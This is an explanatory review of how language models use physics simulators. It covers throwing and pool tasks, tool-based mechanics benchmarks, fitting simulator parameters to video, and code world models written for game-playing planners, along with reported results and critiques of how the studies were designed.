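*SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) asked models to choose the height and horizontal speed of a throw so that the ball's third bounce would land within one metre of a point 50 metres away. The model proposed values, a two-dimensional physics engine ran the throw, and the model criticised its attempt and tried again, up to five times. On wavy ground, with two earlier successes in the prompt as examples, Google's PaLM 2 missed by 27 metres on average, which was still far from the target but better than the 38 metres it missed by when it answered once without the simulator. Without examples, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the simulator than without it.

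The same loop achieved almost nothing in a realistic game of pool, where a shot has five parameters. PaLM 2 potted the ball in 2.0% of trials with the simulator and 1.4% without, and GPT-3.5 in 1.1% and 0.7%. A random shot succeeds 0.4% of the time. The loop allowed three tries, and three independent random shots would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^3 \approx 1.2\%$$

GPT-3.5 with a simulator therefore did about as well as someone hitting the ball at random three times.

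Newer models do better, but not reliably. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 105 mechanics problems, each set in a MuJoCo scene. The models had 26 tools for applying forces, advancing time, reading velocities, and adding or removing objects. Many problems leave out facts that the model has to measure. One asks which sphere is hollow, and the model can find out by letting the spheres roll, because a hollow one picks up speed more slowly. The models knew in advance how many rounds of tool use they had, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong.

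| Accuracy by number of rounds allowed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4% | 37.1% | 46.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% |

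Scores ranged from 25% to 67%. Gemini and Kimi improved steadily with more rounds, while four of the seven models ended within two percentage points of where they started. Some of Gemini's improvement may have come from more of its runs finishing in time.

Chan and colleagues attribute most failures to poor procedure rather than gaps in the models' knowledge of physics. In one problem, the model had to find a friction coefficient by tilting a ramp until a block began to slide. DeepSeek R1 never tilted the ramp. It calculated an angle from the block's coordinates and submitted an answer after two of its five rounds. In another problem, Qwen tried to measure the period of a pendulum but failed to set it swinging. It simulated a tenth of a second, detected no movement and used the textbook formula instead.

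This explanation fits many of the runs but not all of the scores. The hardest group of problems involves one physical concept and a procedure of more than three steps, in which later steps depend on earlier measurements. GPT-5.5 scored 37% on this group, and the other models scored 25% or less. Another group requires equally long procedures and several concepts at once, yet GPT-5.5 scored 67% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%. If long procedures were the main obstacle, both groups should be hard. Shortcuts may partly explain the difference. The pendulum problem, which is in the second group, states the pendulum's length, so the formula gives the period without any experiment. Qwen's answer to it was within the permitted 5%.

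Some of the failures also come from flaws in the benchmark. One question asks which of two ropes is under more tension, but the answer key gives the number of the weight hanging from that rope. GLM-5 identified the right rope and gave its number, but was marked wrong. Every model had the simulator, so PhysMent can't show how much the simulator helped.

### Trusting the tool too much

In two PhysMent runs, models based their answers on simulations that were set up incorrectly. In one, Kimi simulated pushing two blocks with equal force. The block with low friction moved 0.1 metres and the one with high friction moved 4 metres, because the scene file contained the wrong friction values. Kimi remarked that this was physically backwards but still answered according to the simulation. In the other, the question described a spinning disk with a mass of 2 kilograms, but the disk in the scene had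 a mass of 3.14 kilograms. GPT-5.5 used the simulated mass and gave the energy as 19.6 joules instead of 12.5.

The models are not entirely to blame, since a scientist who always preferred theory to measurement would miss discoveries. In the case of the disk, GPT-5.5 was right about the object in the simulator. But an error in setting up a scene can lead a model to abandon a correct belief, and a tool's average gain doesn't show these cases. *ReVision* (2026) counts similar cases for web search and a Python interpreter. A large Qwen model answered 11,572 questions about images with and without these tools. The tools raised its overall accuracy on all six benchmarks, but they also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In one example, the model saw the picture correctly but then went with conflicting evidence from the web.

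Tools can also worsen the reasoning behind a correct answer. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models with and without a code interpreter on 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems, chosen so that running code would help but not be enough to solve them. The interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but in head-to-head comparisons of reasoning, the models without it won up to 41.5% more often. With the interpreter, the models' errors shifted from arithmetic to faulty logic and unjustified assumptions. A typical shortcut in mathematics is to check many cases by computer and present the pattern as proved.

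In physics, this shortcut means simulating one scene and treating the result as a law. That does little harm if someone only needs to know where a particular ball will land, but the reasoning matters if they want to know what would happen with a different ball, because the simulation covered only the first one.

### From columns of numbers to described events

What the model is given after a simulation also matters. Mind's Eye reduced each run to one sentence, which was possible because its designers knew in advance what each question would be about. Without that knowledge, the obvious alternative is to give the model the whole rollout, also called a trace.

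Traces are long. Take ten balls simulated for two seconds in steps of 0.005 seconds. Each ball needs three numbers for its position, four for its orientation and six for its linear and angular velocity, so the trace contains

$$400 \times 10 \times 13 = 52{,}000$$

numbers. Nowhere among them does it say that a ball hit a cushion. To find that out, a reader has to notice that one component of the ball's velocity changed sign while the ball was at the edge of the table. Keeping only every hundredth step makes the trace shorter, but may drop the moment of contact.

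Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, translate traces into lists of events such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound", each with its time and the objects involved. A short program detects each type of event. To find these programs, a language model writes many variants and an automatic score selects among them:

$$\text{score} = \rho + \eta - \lambda - \psi$$

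The correlation $\rho$ is high when pairs of traces in which the objects move alike also get similar event lists. The term $\eta$ rewards a program for detecting something that the existing detectors miss, while $\lambda$ and $\psi$ penalise long and slow programs. This scoring needs no hand-labelled events, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct detector. One pool detector scored fairly well even though it reported lasting states, such as rolling, at every time step.

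Memery and Subr tested the event lists on three kinds of puzzle, allowing ten attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model received either pictures of what had happened or a list of events with a picture of the starting position. The table gives the results for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model when the lists used event types that people had named.

| Puzzle | Pictures | Event list |
|---|---|---|
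| Pot a ball in pool | 49% | 86% |
| Remove obstacles at the right moments so that a ball drops out | 45% | 56% |
| Place a ball so that two other objects touch | 13% | 22% |

Event lists were also much shorter, so summarising a pool shot took 964 tokens instead of 5,505. Results were similar in most cases when a language model named the event types. The main weakness is that the experiment compares events with pictures, not with raw numbers, so the argument against raw traces depends more on their length than on this experiment.

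Translating events into sentences isn't enough on its own. SimLM had done this for its pool shots, using the same simulator, and its models still failed about 98% of the time. But those models were much weaker and had three tries instead of ten, so we can't isolate the effect of the descriptions by comparing the two results.

Event detectors also let a language model turn a goal such as "pot the 9-ball without touching a cushion" into a program that scores a simulated shot by which of the required events occurred. A standard search algorithm then tries shots in the simulator and keeps the best, so the language model doesn't have to guess a cue angle. Memery and Subr found that this search succeeded more often than one scored only on whether each shot met the goal, because the program gives partial credit.

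### Which questions suit a simulation

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, written before any of these systems existed, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus conclude that simulation works best when the task is to predict, the information is complete, a good theory of the situation exists, and the range of sizes and times is not extreme. In other situations, they argue, simulation is inefficient or impossible.

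Their clearest examples involve containers. Someone packs a shirt in a suitcase, locks it and checks it in on a flight to Chicago. The airline loses the suitcase, and three days later it turns up in Dallas, battered but still locked. Nobody could simulate those three days, because nobody knows what happened to the suitcase. But a single rule, that an object in a closed container stays there, is enough to conclude that the shirt is still inside.

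The usual way to simulate a scene with missing information is to run it many times with random values for the unknowns and count the outcomes. Davis and Marcus accept that this often works but point out that it can miss rare outcomes that matter. If a tool is balanced on a scaffold above someone's head, a hundred simulations in which it lands elsewhere don't show that the person is safe. The method also needs a plausible probability for each possible value, and there is no natural way to assign probabilities to something like the shape of an unseen object.

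Mind's Eye fills the gaps with fixed values, and a small change to its questions shows the danger. Suppose that X is heavier than Y and that someone also pushes X harder. Which accelerates more? The question doesn't contain enough information to tell. If "heavier" becomes masses of 10 and 1 and "harder" becomes forces of 10 and 1, the accelerations are

$$a_X = \frac{10}{10} = 1, \qquad a_Y = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

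and the hint would state that they are equal. The engine has made no mistake, but the answer is an accident of the numbers. A person who knows that acceleration is force divided by mass can see that the answer depends on the ratio. UTOPIA avoids the problem because its questions have definite answers.

Even with complete information, an engine can be wrong. Davis and Marcus cite a 2007 evaluation in which all seven engines predicted that three spheres, dropped exactly one on top of another, would form a stack. This is a valid solution of the equations, but the slightest disturbance would topple real spheres. If one of these engines had supplied both the hints and the answer key for such a question, as MuJoCo did for UTOPIA, the error would have gone unnoticed.

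The experiments mostly agree with Davis and Marcus's argument. APEX's physics questions meet all four conditions, and its gains on them are the largest. In SimLM, the model has to work backwards from a landing point to a throw, which is not prediction, and the simulator helped much less. PhysMent's tasks often require finding a hidden property, which is also not prediction. PhysMent is an easier case than the ones that worried Davis and Marcus, because a complete simulated scene already exists and the model only has to query it, yet most models still failed about half the time or more. The pool results with event lists are a partial exception, because repeated simulation helped a model find an action that reaches a goal. Davis and Marcus had allowed for this when the possible actions are few and simple, and cited a program that planned shots in miniature golf.

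Their objection is weaker against a hybrid than against an engine alone, because a language model has also learned rules. Any current language model can give the shirt's location. People also seem to combine simulation with rules. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people watched a bouncing ball and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. Their answers mostly fitted a model in which people simulate the ball's path with some random error. But when the layout forced the ball to reach one target first whatever its path, people answered much sooner than the simulation model predicted.

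A hybrid with the same flexibility would have to detect when a rule is enough and when the question leaves out something a simulation needs. Mind's Eye and APEX don't do this, because both run the engine every time. They also don't have to find missing facts about a real scene, such as the friction of a table seen only in a video.

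## Fitting a simulator to an observed scene

To simulate a puck sliding across a table, a simulator needs a number for the friction, but a video of the puck shows only its motion. Mind's Eye used fixed values for such unknowns, which works only if the answer doesn't depend on them. The alternative is system identification, which means searching for values that make the simulator reproduce the recorded motion.

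### Guess, simulate, compare, adjust

Suppose the first frames of the video give the puck's speed as 2 metres per second, and the puck comes to rest after 0.82 metres. The unknown is the friction coefficient $c$. Friction slows the puck at a constant rate of $9.81\,c$ metres per second squared, so a puck with starting speed $v$ stops after

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 9.81 \cdot c}$$

A first guess of 0.5 for the friction coefficient is too high, because the simulated puck stops after 0.41 metres, half the real distance. With 0.2, the puck slides 1.02 metres, which is too far. With 0.25, it stops after 0.82 metres, as in the video.

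For a single puck, one could solve the formula for $c$ and skip the search. Once several objects collide there is usually no formula to solve, and the search has to compare whole paths. Let $y_t$ be the observed positions in frame $t$ and $\hat y_t(\theta)$ the simulated ones with parameters $\theta$. The usual measure of error is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \lVert \hat y_t(\theta) - y_t \rVert^2$$

and the task is to find the $\theta$ that makes it smallest.

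Classical optimizers choose the next guess from the errors of earlier guesses, without using any knowledge of what friction does. A person who saw a simulated puck stop too early would lower the friction. A vision-language model can do something similar. *Vid2Sid* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a video of a robot finger alongside a video of its simulation. Gemini described the simulated finger as too slow and too heavily damped, and proposed cutting the friction setting from 143 to 25 and the damping from 190 to 30. This single step reduced the error from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels.

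### LLMPhy and the classical optimizers

*LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) presents a question-answering system built on this idea. In its main test, TraySim, the system must predict which objects stay upright when a pusher strikes a tray of bottles, wine glasses and martini glasses. The test has 100 simulated problems. To learn how the objects behave, the system receives a recording of the same kinds of objects in another arrangement, struck at another speed.

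The first phase looks for the hidden parameters. Each kind of object has its own sliding friction, stiffness, damping and inertia, so three kinds make twelve unknowns. A language model writes a short program that contains its guesses, MuJoCo runs the program, and the error goes back into the prompt along with all earlier attempts. The objective is

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} \big\lVert \mathrm{SIM}(\pi(\Phi)) - \tau(X) \big\rVert^2$$

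where $\Phi$ is the list of parameters, $\pi(\Phi)$ is the program that contains them, SIM is the simulator and $\tau(X)$ is the set of paths in the recording $X$. The loop runs for at most 30 rounds.

In the second phase, a vision-language model estimates the type, colour and grid position of each object from pictures of the new tray. The simulator renders this layout, and the model corrects the layout for up to five rounds. The simulator then runs the new impact with the fitted parameters and returns the objects that are still standing.

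Cherian and colleagues report 6 to 12% higher accuracy with the language model than with two classical optimizers that replaced it in the first phase. Bayesian optimization statistically estimates how the error depends on the parameters and tries the most promising point next. CMA-ES draws a batch of guesses from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The table shows the TraySim results, scored by the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of upright objects.

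| Parameters from | Layout from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | GPT-4o | 59.6% |
| CMA-ES | GPT-4o | 59.7% |
| o1-mini | GPT-4o | 62.0% |
| o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 66.3% |
| True values | GPT-4.1 | 68.3% |

The reported gain on TraySim is from 59.7% to 66.3%, but the two systems also used different models to find the layout. When both used GPT-4o for this, the language model led CMA-ES by 2.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Given the true layout, CMA-ES scored 75.8% and three language models scored between 77.3% and 79.8%.

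The upper end of the range comes from a second test, CLEVRER-LLMPhy, in which a rolling sphere sets off collisions. When all three methods were given the true layout, the language model scored 97.2%, Bayesian optimization 91.7% and CMA-ES 85.2%. This comparison is cleaner, but it covers only 35 problems.

All the methods had the same number of rounds, which favours the language model, because a round of classical optimization takes much less compute than a call to a language model. With 100 rounds, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimization reached 60.7% and 61.0% on TraySim. Strong language models tend to find good values early, but CMA-ES eventually reaches a lower path error than o1, the best of them.

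Cherian and colleagues credit the language model's knowledge of what the parameters mean. They use names such as "sliding-friction" in their programs so that the model can apply this knowledge, and they cite its logs as evidence. The log they print doesn't support this very well. After two attempts, the model changed the bottle's friction from 0.25 to 0.23 and labelled the change a "slight increase". Most of its later steps adjust every parameter at once by tiny amounts.

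Qiu and colleagues also got mixed results. They gave Gemini and five classical methods ten rounds each, then measured the error on new motions. On the finger, Gemini averaged 10.9 pixels and the best classical method averaged 12.1, but Gemini's three runs ranged from 4.9 to 19.5. On a soft tentacle, Gemini did slightly worse than CMA-ES in air (53.0 against 52.1) and slightly worse than Bayesian optimization under water (73.3 against 71.7). Removing the videos from Gemini's input raised its error by 66% on the finger but lowered it by 38% on the tentacle.

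### When the recording doesn't determine the parameters

A low error doesn't guarantee correct parameters. We can infer the friction coefficient from the video of the sliding puck, but every mass fits that video equally well, as it does the video of the falling ball.

A collision reveals more. Suppose the puck hits a second one head-on at speed $v$. Let $r$ be the second puck's mass divided by the first's, and let $e$ be the restitution, which is 1 for a perfectly bouncy collision and 0 if the pucks don't bounce apart at all. The second puck moves off at

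$$v_2 = \frac{1+e}{1+r}\,v$$

Only the ratio of the masses appears, so making both pucks ten times heavier changes nothing. If the first puck is out of view after the collision, even the ratio remains unknown. Equal masses with $e = 1$ give $v_2 = v$, but so does a second puck half as heavy with $e = 0.5$. Both settings match the video perfectly, so no optimizer can determine from it which is correct. But if the second puck hit the first at speed $v$, the first would move off at $v$ in the equal-mass case and at half that speed in the other.

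TraySim seems to have this problem. LLMPhy's average error was 0.30 for friction (true values between 0.1 and 1), 0.30 for inertia and 0.32 for stiffness (both between 0 and 1), and 2.87 for damping (between 0 and 10). If the true values were spread evenly over these ranges, always guessing the midpoint would give average errors of about 0.23, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.5. By this measure, LLMPhy and both classical optimizers did worse than a constant guess on all four parameters. Yet LLMPhy's fitted simulators scored over 77% with the true layout, compared with 51% for random parameters. They evidently reproduced enough of the motion to answer many of the questions without having the right parameters.

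One way to deal with missing information is to record a different motion. In *D-REX* (2026), a robot pushes an object in a way that reduces the effect of friction, so the object's path depends mainly on its mass.

Another is to rely on prior knowledge, which a language model can supply. In a real-world test, Cherian and colleagues had a robot push a tray of boxes and estimated the boxes' parameters from video. For a box that weighed about 18 grams, CMA-ES estimated 0.76 grams, Bayesian optimization 49.1, and LLMPhy 8.7 or 12.0, depending on the language model. None of these estimates is accurate, but the language models' were more plausible for something like an empty cereal box. LLMPhy fitted the original recording about as well as the classical methods and predicted other pushing speeds better.

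Qiu and colleagues found a clearer effect when they replaced the real robots with simulated ones whose parameters they knew. Gemini's estimates were off by 9% on average for the finger and 12% for the tentacle, compared with 28 to 98% for the classical methods. Those methods often arrived at wrong values whose errors offset each other.

Neither remedy helps if the simulator lacks the right physics. The tentacle's simulator uses a simple drag formula and leaves out turbulence. Under water, all six methods ended with errors between 72 and 81 pixels because no parameter setting could make up for the missing turbulence.

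### Dividing the work in Asking the World

LLMPhy uses a language model for a job that classical algorithms already do fairly well, and it is limited to a few dozen guesses. Classical searches often try far more. For example, *PaletteSim* (2026) fits a simulator to a walking robot and to tossed boxes with up to 80 rounds of 640 candidates, or 51,200 settings.

*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classical search to find the numerical values and a language model to choose what to represent. The system uses Gemini 3 Flash without training it on the test material, and works in two stages.

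In the first stage, Gemini reads the questions and identifies the relevant objects. It calls vision tools that outline these objects, track them and reconstruct their shapes. It then chooses a physical description for each one, such as a rigid body, a soft body, cloth, rope or fluid, and a search fits the parameters. If the simulated motion still doesn't match the video, Gemini can revise its choices. In one case, it switched an object from a rigid body to a soft body after detecting in the video that the object deformed.

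The second stage runs experiments on copies of the fitted simulation. To work out what would have happened on a billiard table without the brown ball, the system removes that ball, reruns the scene and reads off the collisions.

The search algorithm is the cross-entropy method. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters, with mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ in round $k$, and repeats these steps:

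1. Draw a batch of candidate settings from the distribution.
2. Simulate each candidate and measure how far its motion is from the video.
3. Keep the best few, called the elite, and compute their mean $\hat\mu_k$ and spread $\hat\sigma_k$.
4. Move the distribution towards the elite:

$$\mu_{k+1} = \alpha\,\mu_k + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_k$$

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \max\big(\sigma_{\min},\; \alpha\,\sigma_k + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_k\big)$$

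The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the old distribution in each update. The minimum spread $\sigma_{\min}$ keeps the search from settling on one value too soon. For the sliding puck, the search might start with a mean friction of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. If the elite has a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the next round uses a mean of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 and a spread of 0.08. Zeng and colleagues fit a short stretch of video first and then extend it, so that the early motion is roughly right before the fit includes later collisions.

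### What each part contributes

Zeng and colleagues tested the system on two sets of simulated videos. CLEVRER's five-second videos show simple solid objects sliding and colliding on a tabletop. The questions are about what caused an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened without a certain object. An answer counts only if the system judges every option correctly, so random guessing scores about 11%. ContPhy's videos show ropes, cloth, soft balls and fluids, and its questions cover physical properties, future events, counterfactuals and ways to reach a goal.

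To measure what each part contributes, they ran four versions on 100 scenes from each set. All four used Gemini 3 Flash.

| What the model had | CLEVRER | ContPhy |
|---|---|---|
| The video alone | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Structured perception added (outlines, tracks and shapes) | 42.1% | 51.4% |
| One simulation, built and run without revision | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| Revision and further experiments | 82.3% | 68.0% |

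The second row is a useful control because that version already had the objects' measured positions. Running a simulation raised its accuracy on CLEVRER by 33 points. The gain was largest on counterfactual questions, where accuracy rose from 9.7% to 70.8%. Measured positions record only what happened, so a model that has them still has to work out collisions that never took place.

On ContPhy, the simulation added 8 points and revision added another 9. Revision may have helped more there because a scene can combine several materials, which makes the right description harder to choose. The full system also used more computation than the other versions, and it was not compared with a version that used the same amount without simulating.

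The model also has to connect the words of a question to the objects in the simulation. When Zeng and colleagues removed the table that matched descriptions to simulated objects, accuracy fell to 70.1% on CLEVRER and 62.5% on ContPhy.

### Badly fitted simulators

In a separate experiment on the 100 CLEVRER scenes, Zeng and colleagues kept the simulator and changed how they fitted it. Random search tried settings at random, using the same number of simulations as the cross-entropy method.

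| Fitting method | Median path error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (default parameters) | 29 cm | 26.7% |
| Random search | 3.5 cm | 43.5% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.8 cm | 82.8% |

Replacing the cross-entropy method with random search nearly halved accuracy, although the typical path was off by only a few centimetres. An error of this size can determine whether two objects collide, which changes everything that happens afterwards. The strict scoring also adds to the drop, since accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when each option was counted separately.

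With default parameters, the system did worse than Gemini had done with the video alone. On counterfactual questions it got about 1% right, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The simulator still ran and returned definite collisions, and the model had no independent way to detect that they were wrong.

How much a poor fit reduces accuracy depends on the question. On CLEVRER's predictive questions, all three methods scored above 90%, and default parameters did slightly better than fitted ones. On ContPhy, the simulator scored 60.3% overall with default parameters and 67.7% with fitted ones, and both beat the video alone. Fitting reduced accuracy on ContPhy's goal-driven questions from 80.5% to 65.9%, though the sample had only about 40 of them. A closer match to the video therefore usually, but not always, leads to more accurate answers.

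The choice of engine mattered too. With the same search, MuJoCo reached 73.8% on CLEVRER, 9 points below Zeng and colleagues' own engine.

### Where GPT-5.5 did better alone

Zeng and colleagues also compared their system with GPT-5.5 answering directly on the larger test sets, which had 4,280 questions from CLEVRER and 1,950 from ContPhy.

| Questions | Asking the World | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
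| CLEVRER, all | 80.8% | 67.2% |
| CLEVRER, counterfactual | 75.2% | 51.3% |
| ContPhy, all | 70.6% | 67.0% |
| ContPhy, physical properties | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| ContPhy, predictive | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| ContPhy, counterfactual | 63.0% | 69.5% |
| ContPhy, goal-driven | 67.2% | 69.1% |

GPT-5.5 was ahead on ContPhy's counterfactual and goal-driven questions, the two kinds that ask about changes to the scene. A simulator should help most with these, and on CLEVRER it did. The results may differ because cloth and fluids are harder to reconstruct and simulate than solid blocks, which makes an edited simulation less reliable. A strong model can sometimes answer without a simulation, for example by reasoning that a ramp in the way will divert the water.

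The comparison is uneven in both directions. GPT-5.5 saw only eight still frames from each video, while Gemini received the video itself. But the hybrid was built on Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker model, which scored 42.5% on ContPhy without the simulator. Attaching the simulator to Qwen3-VL also raised its scores, from 38.9% to 76.3% on the CLEVRER sample and from 45.2% to 62.5% on the ContPhy sample. Zeng and colleagues did not attach it to GPT-5.5, so it is unknown how much a stronger model would gain. They also left out the systems that other researchers had trained on CLEVRER without a language model.

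Zeng and colleagues ran a small test on real footage, with 60 videos and one question about each. The hybrid answered 71.7% correctly, GPT-5.5 43.3% and Gemini alone 33.3%. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was large for billiards (85% to 35%) but only two questions for toy cars (60% to 50%). Nobody can film what would have happened without a certain ball, so human observers supplied the answers to the billiards questions. The researchers kept only the cases in which the observers were confident, which probably made the test easier than billiards in general.

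### PhysMind and VDAWorld

*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system from the same group, uses formulas instead of a stepped simulation. It represents motion as a series of simple stretches, such as a straight slide that friction brings to a stop, separated by instantaneous collisions. It computes each stretch directly, as in the formula for the puck, so no error builds up from time steps. The formulas cover only simple motions, and the only change to a scene the system can simulate is removing an object.

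PhysMind scored 72.6% on CLEVRER. It beat GPT-5.5 by 19 points on counterfactual questions but trailed it by 19 points on predictive ones. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can often answer predictive questions by just continuing the motion it has seen. Their experiments also support the finding about bad fits. When they replaced the formulas with fixed time steps, accuracy on 100 scenes dropped from 73.1% to 30.8%. The model did better, at about 40.5%, when it was given the tracked paths and no simulation.

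Yang and colleagues traced each of the 117 errors in those scenes to its earliest visible cause. About 92% arose while the system was building the simulation, through faulty outlines, wrong collision times, small errors in the paths, or objects that were barely in view. Mistakes in using a correct simulation were rare. On Physion++, a test that requires inferring properties such as mass and friction to predict whether objects will touch, PhysMind scored 59.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, a difference of six trials out of 384. Guessing gives about 49%.

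*VDAWorld* (O'Mahony, Cipolla and Tewari, 2025) sets up a simulation from a single picture and a caption, without any fitting. Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses a two- or three-dimensional description and a suitable kind of simulator, and infers how things are likely to move. A still picture shows no motion to compare the simulation with, so speeds and friction remain educated guesses.

On Physics-IQ, which compares predictions with videos of real experiments, VDAWorld scored 37.3 out of 100 in a single attempt, and the video generator Wan2.2 scored 36.8. VDAWorld scored higher on solid objects but lower on fluids (29.1 against 39.5) and heat (17.4 against 23.6). It did much better on 40 school physics problems whose pictures and captions specify all the starting conditions, with a total error of 75, compared with 133 when Gemini answered the same questions directly.

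## Having the language model write the simulator as code

Fitting estimates the parameters of an existing simulator. A newly invented game has only a rulebook, so there is no simulator to fit. A language model can instead write the simulator as code, which is called a code world model. The language model can then make mistakes only when writing the program, rather than at every step of a rollout, and someone can test the program before relying on it.

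### From a rulebook to a program

A planner can use such a program only if it has a fixed set of functions. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, requires five. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and the functions do the following:

| Function | What it returns in Connect Four |
|---|---|
| `initial_state` | An empty grid and the player who moves first |
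| `legal_actions` | The columns that still have room |
| `apply_action` | The grid after a disc has dropped, with the other player to move |
| `is_terminal` | Whether the game is over |
| `returns` | 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both after a draw |

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Players who move at random play some games, and the harness records every state, move and result.
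2. The language model reads the rulebook and some of the recorded games, and writes the functions.
3. A test program replays the recorded transitions through the functions. If the code crashes or a prediction differs from the record, the language model receives the error and revises the code.
4. When every prediction matches, a planner searches over the program to choose moves. The language model has no further part in the game.

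The planner is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position and builds a tree of the move sequences it has tried. It mostly simulates moves that have led to good results, but sometimes tries moves it has explored less. It then plays the move it has explored most.

### Games against the model that wrote the code

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write code to simulate ten games. They invented four of the games so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. For each game, Gemini received the rules and five recorded matches. A planner that used the code to run 1,000 simulations per move then played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and recordings but chose its moves directly.

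Five of the games have no hidden information. The code for four of them predicted every transition in a fresh test set, and the code for the fifth, backgammon, predicted 99.93%. The table shows the planner's results over 200 games against each opponent. The last column is for a planner that searched over the true game code.

| Game | Wins–draws–losses against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins–draws–losses against a planner with the true code |
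|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Large tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Chess variant (invented) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |

A player forfeited by crashing or attempting an illegal move, and the harness did not tell the players which moves were legal. All 200 wins at backgammon and nearly all the wins at the chess variant came from forfeits. These wins show that the code kept track of the legal moves and Gemini often did not, but they are little evidence of who would have won a completed game. Connect Four and the large tic-tac-toe are better evidence of that, because almost all of the planner's wins there came from better play.

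Aguilar Martín repeated the Connect Four experiment with GPT-5.4-mini. The planner won 29 of 30 games against the same model playing directly, and neither side made an illegal move. Writing the code and playing the games cost about 14 cents. The code was correct on the first attempt, probably because the model's training data covered the game.

In both experiments the search chooses the moves, and the language model contributes the program. The last column of the table shows how well that program substitutes for the true code. In Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and the chess variant, the planner did about equally well with either. In the large tic-tac-toe, the planner with Gemini's code did better, probably because Gemini had also written a function for judging unfinished positions, which the other planner lacked. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in every game,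 but their detailed results for backgammon show a heavy defeat for the planner with Gemini's code, which they don't explain. Backgammon was also the only game of the five whose code made any errors on the test set.

Card games are harder, because the planner also has to guess the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write another function to propose a possible history of the game, including those cards, that fits what the player has observed. This worked for some games but not for gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 calls to Gemini, the gin rummy program still failed roughly a fifth of its tests, and the planner using it forfeited 94% of its games against the planner using the true code.

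In Hand of War, an invented card game, the more accurate of two programs led to worse play. It predicted 98% of test transitions correctly, but the planner using it won only 33% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and lost about 60%. Gemini wrote the other program without seeing the hidden cards in the recordings. That program reproduced the players' observations less accurately, but the planner using it won over 60% of its games against the random opponent.

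### Exact rollouts and what they are worth to a planner

The experiments with games compare moves, but Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) also compared predictions in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They used their OpenWorld software, which they built mainly to generate training data, and wrote three small worlds whose states are lists of named numbers. One world, "sprint", models a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or tidy its code. Shipping quickly adds "debt", and one rule adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. A debt of 7 adds one bug and a debt of 8 adds two, so a small error in the debt soon causes an error in the number of bugs.

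Schwoebel and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters the rules of each world and had it write a program to simulate it. In a separate condition, the same model predicted each next state directly from the rules. They ran eight 20-step scripts in each world and counted a rollout as correct only if every number was right at every step. The programs got all 24 rollouts right, and the direct predictions got none right. The first wrong prediction came on average at step 1.4 in the sprint world, 2.0 in a world about a hospital queue, and 11.2 in a world about harvesting an orchard.

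The model wrote each program only once, so the 24 perfect rollouts come from three programs. They show that a correct program stays correct, as expected, but they are weak evidence about how often a model this small writes a correct one. In another experiment, programs were right on every test case with 4 interacting rules, but on only 53% with 8 and 15% with 16. A larger model would presumably handle more rules, but Schwoebel and colleagues did not test this.

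They then tested whether better predictions lead to better decisions. A planner in the sprint world used its model to simulate every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, took the first action of the best sequence, and planned again. After 12 steps, its score was the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

| How the agent chose actions | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
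| Three steps ahead, using the program | 7.5 | 0.03 s |
| Three steps ahead, using the true rules | 7.5 | under 0.01 s |
| Two steps ahead, using the language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 s |
| A simple hand-written rule, no model | 5.0 | under 0.01 s |
| Random actions | 3.8 | – |

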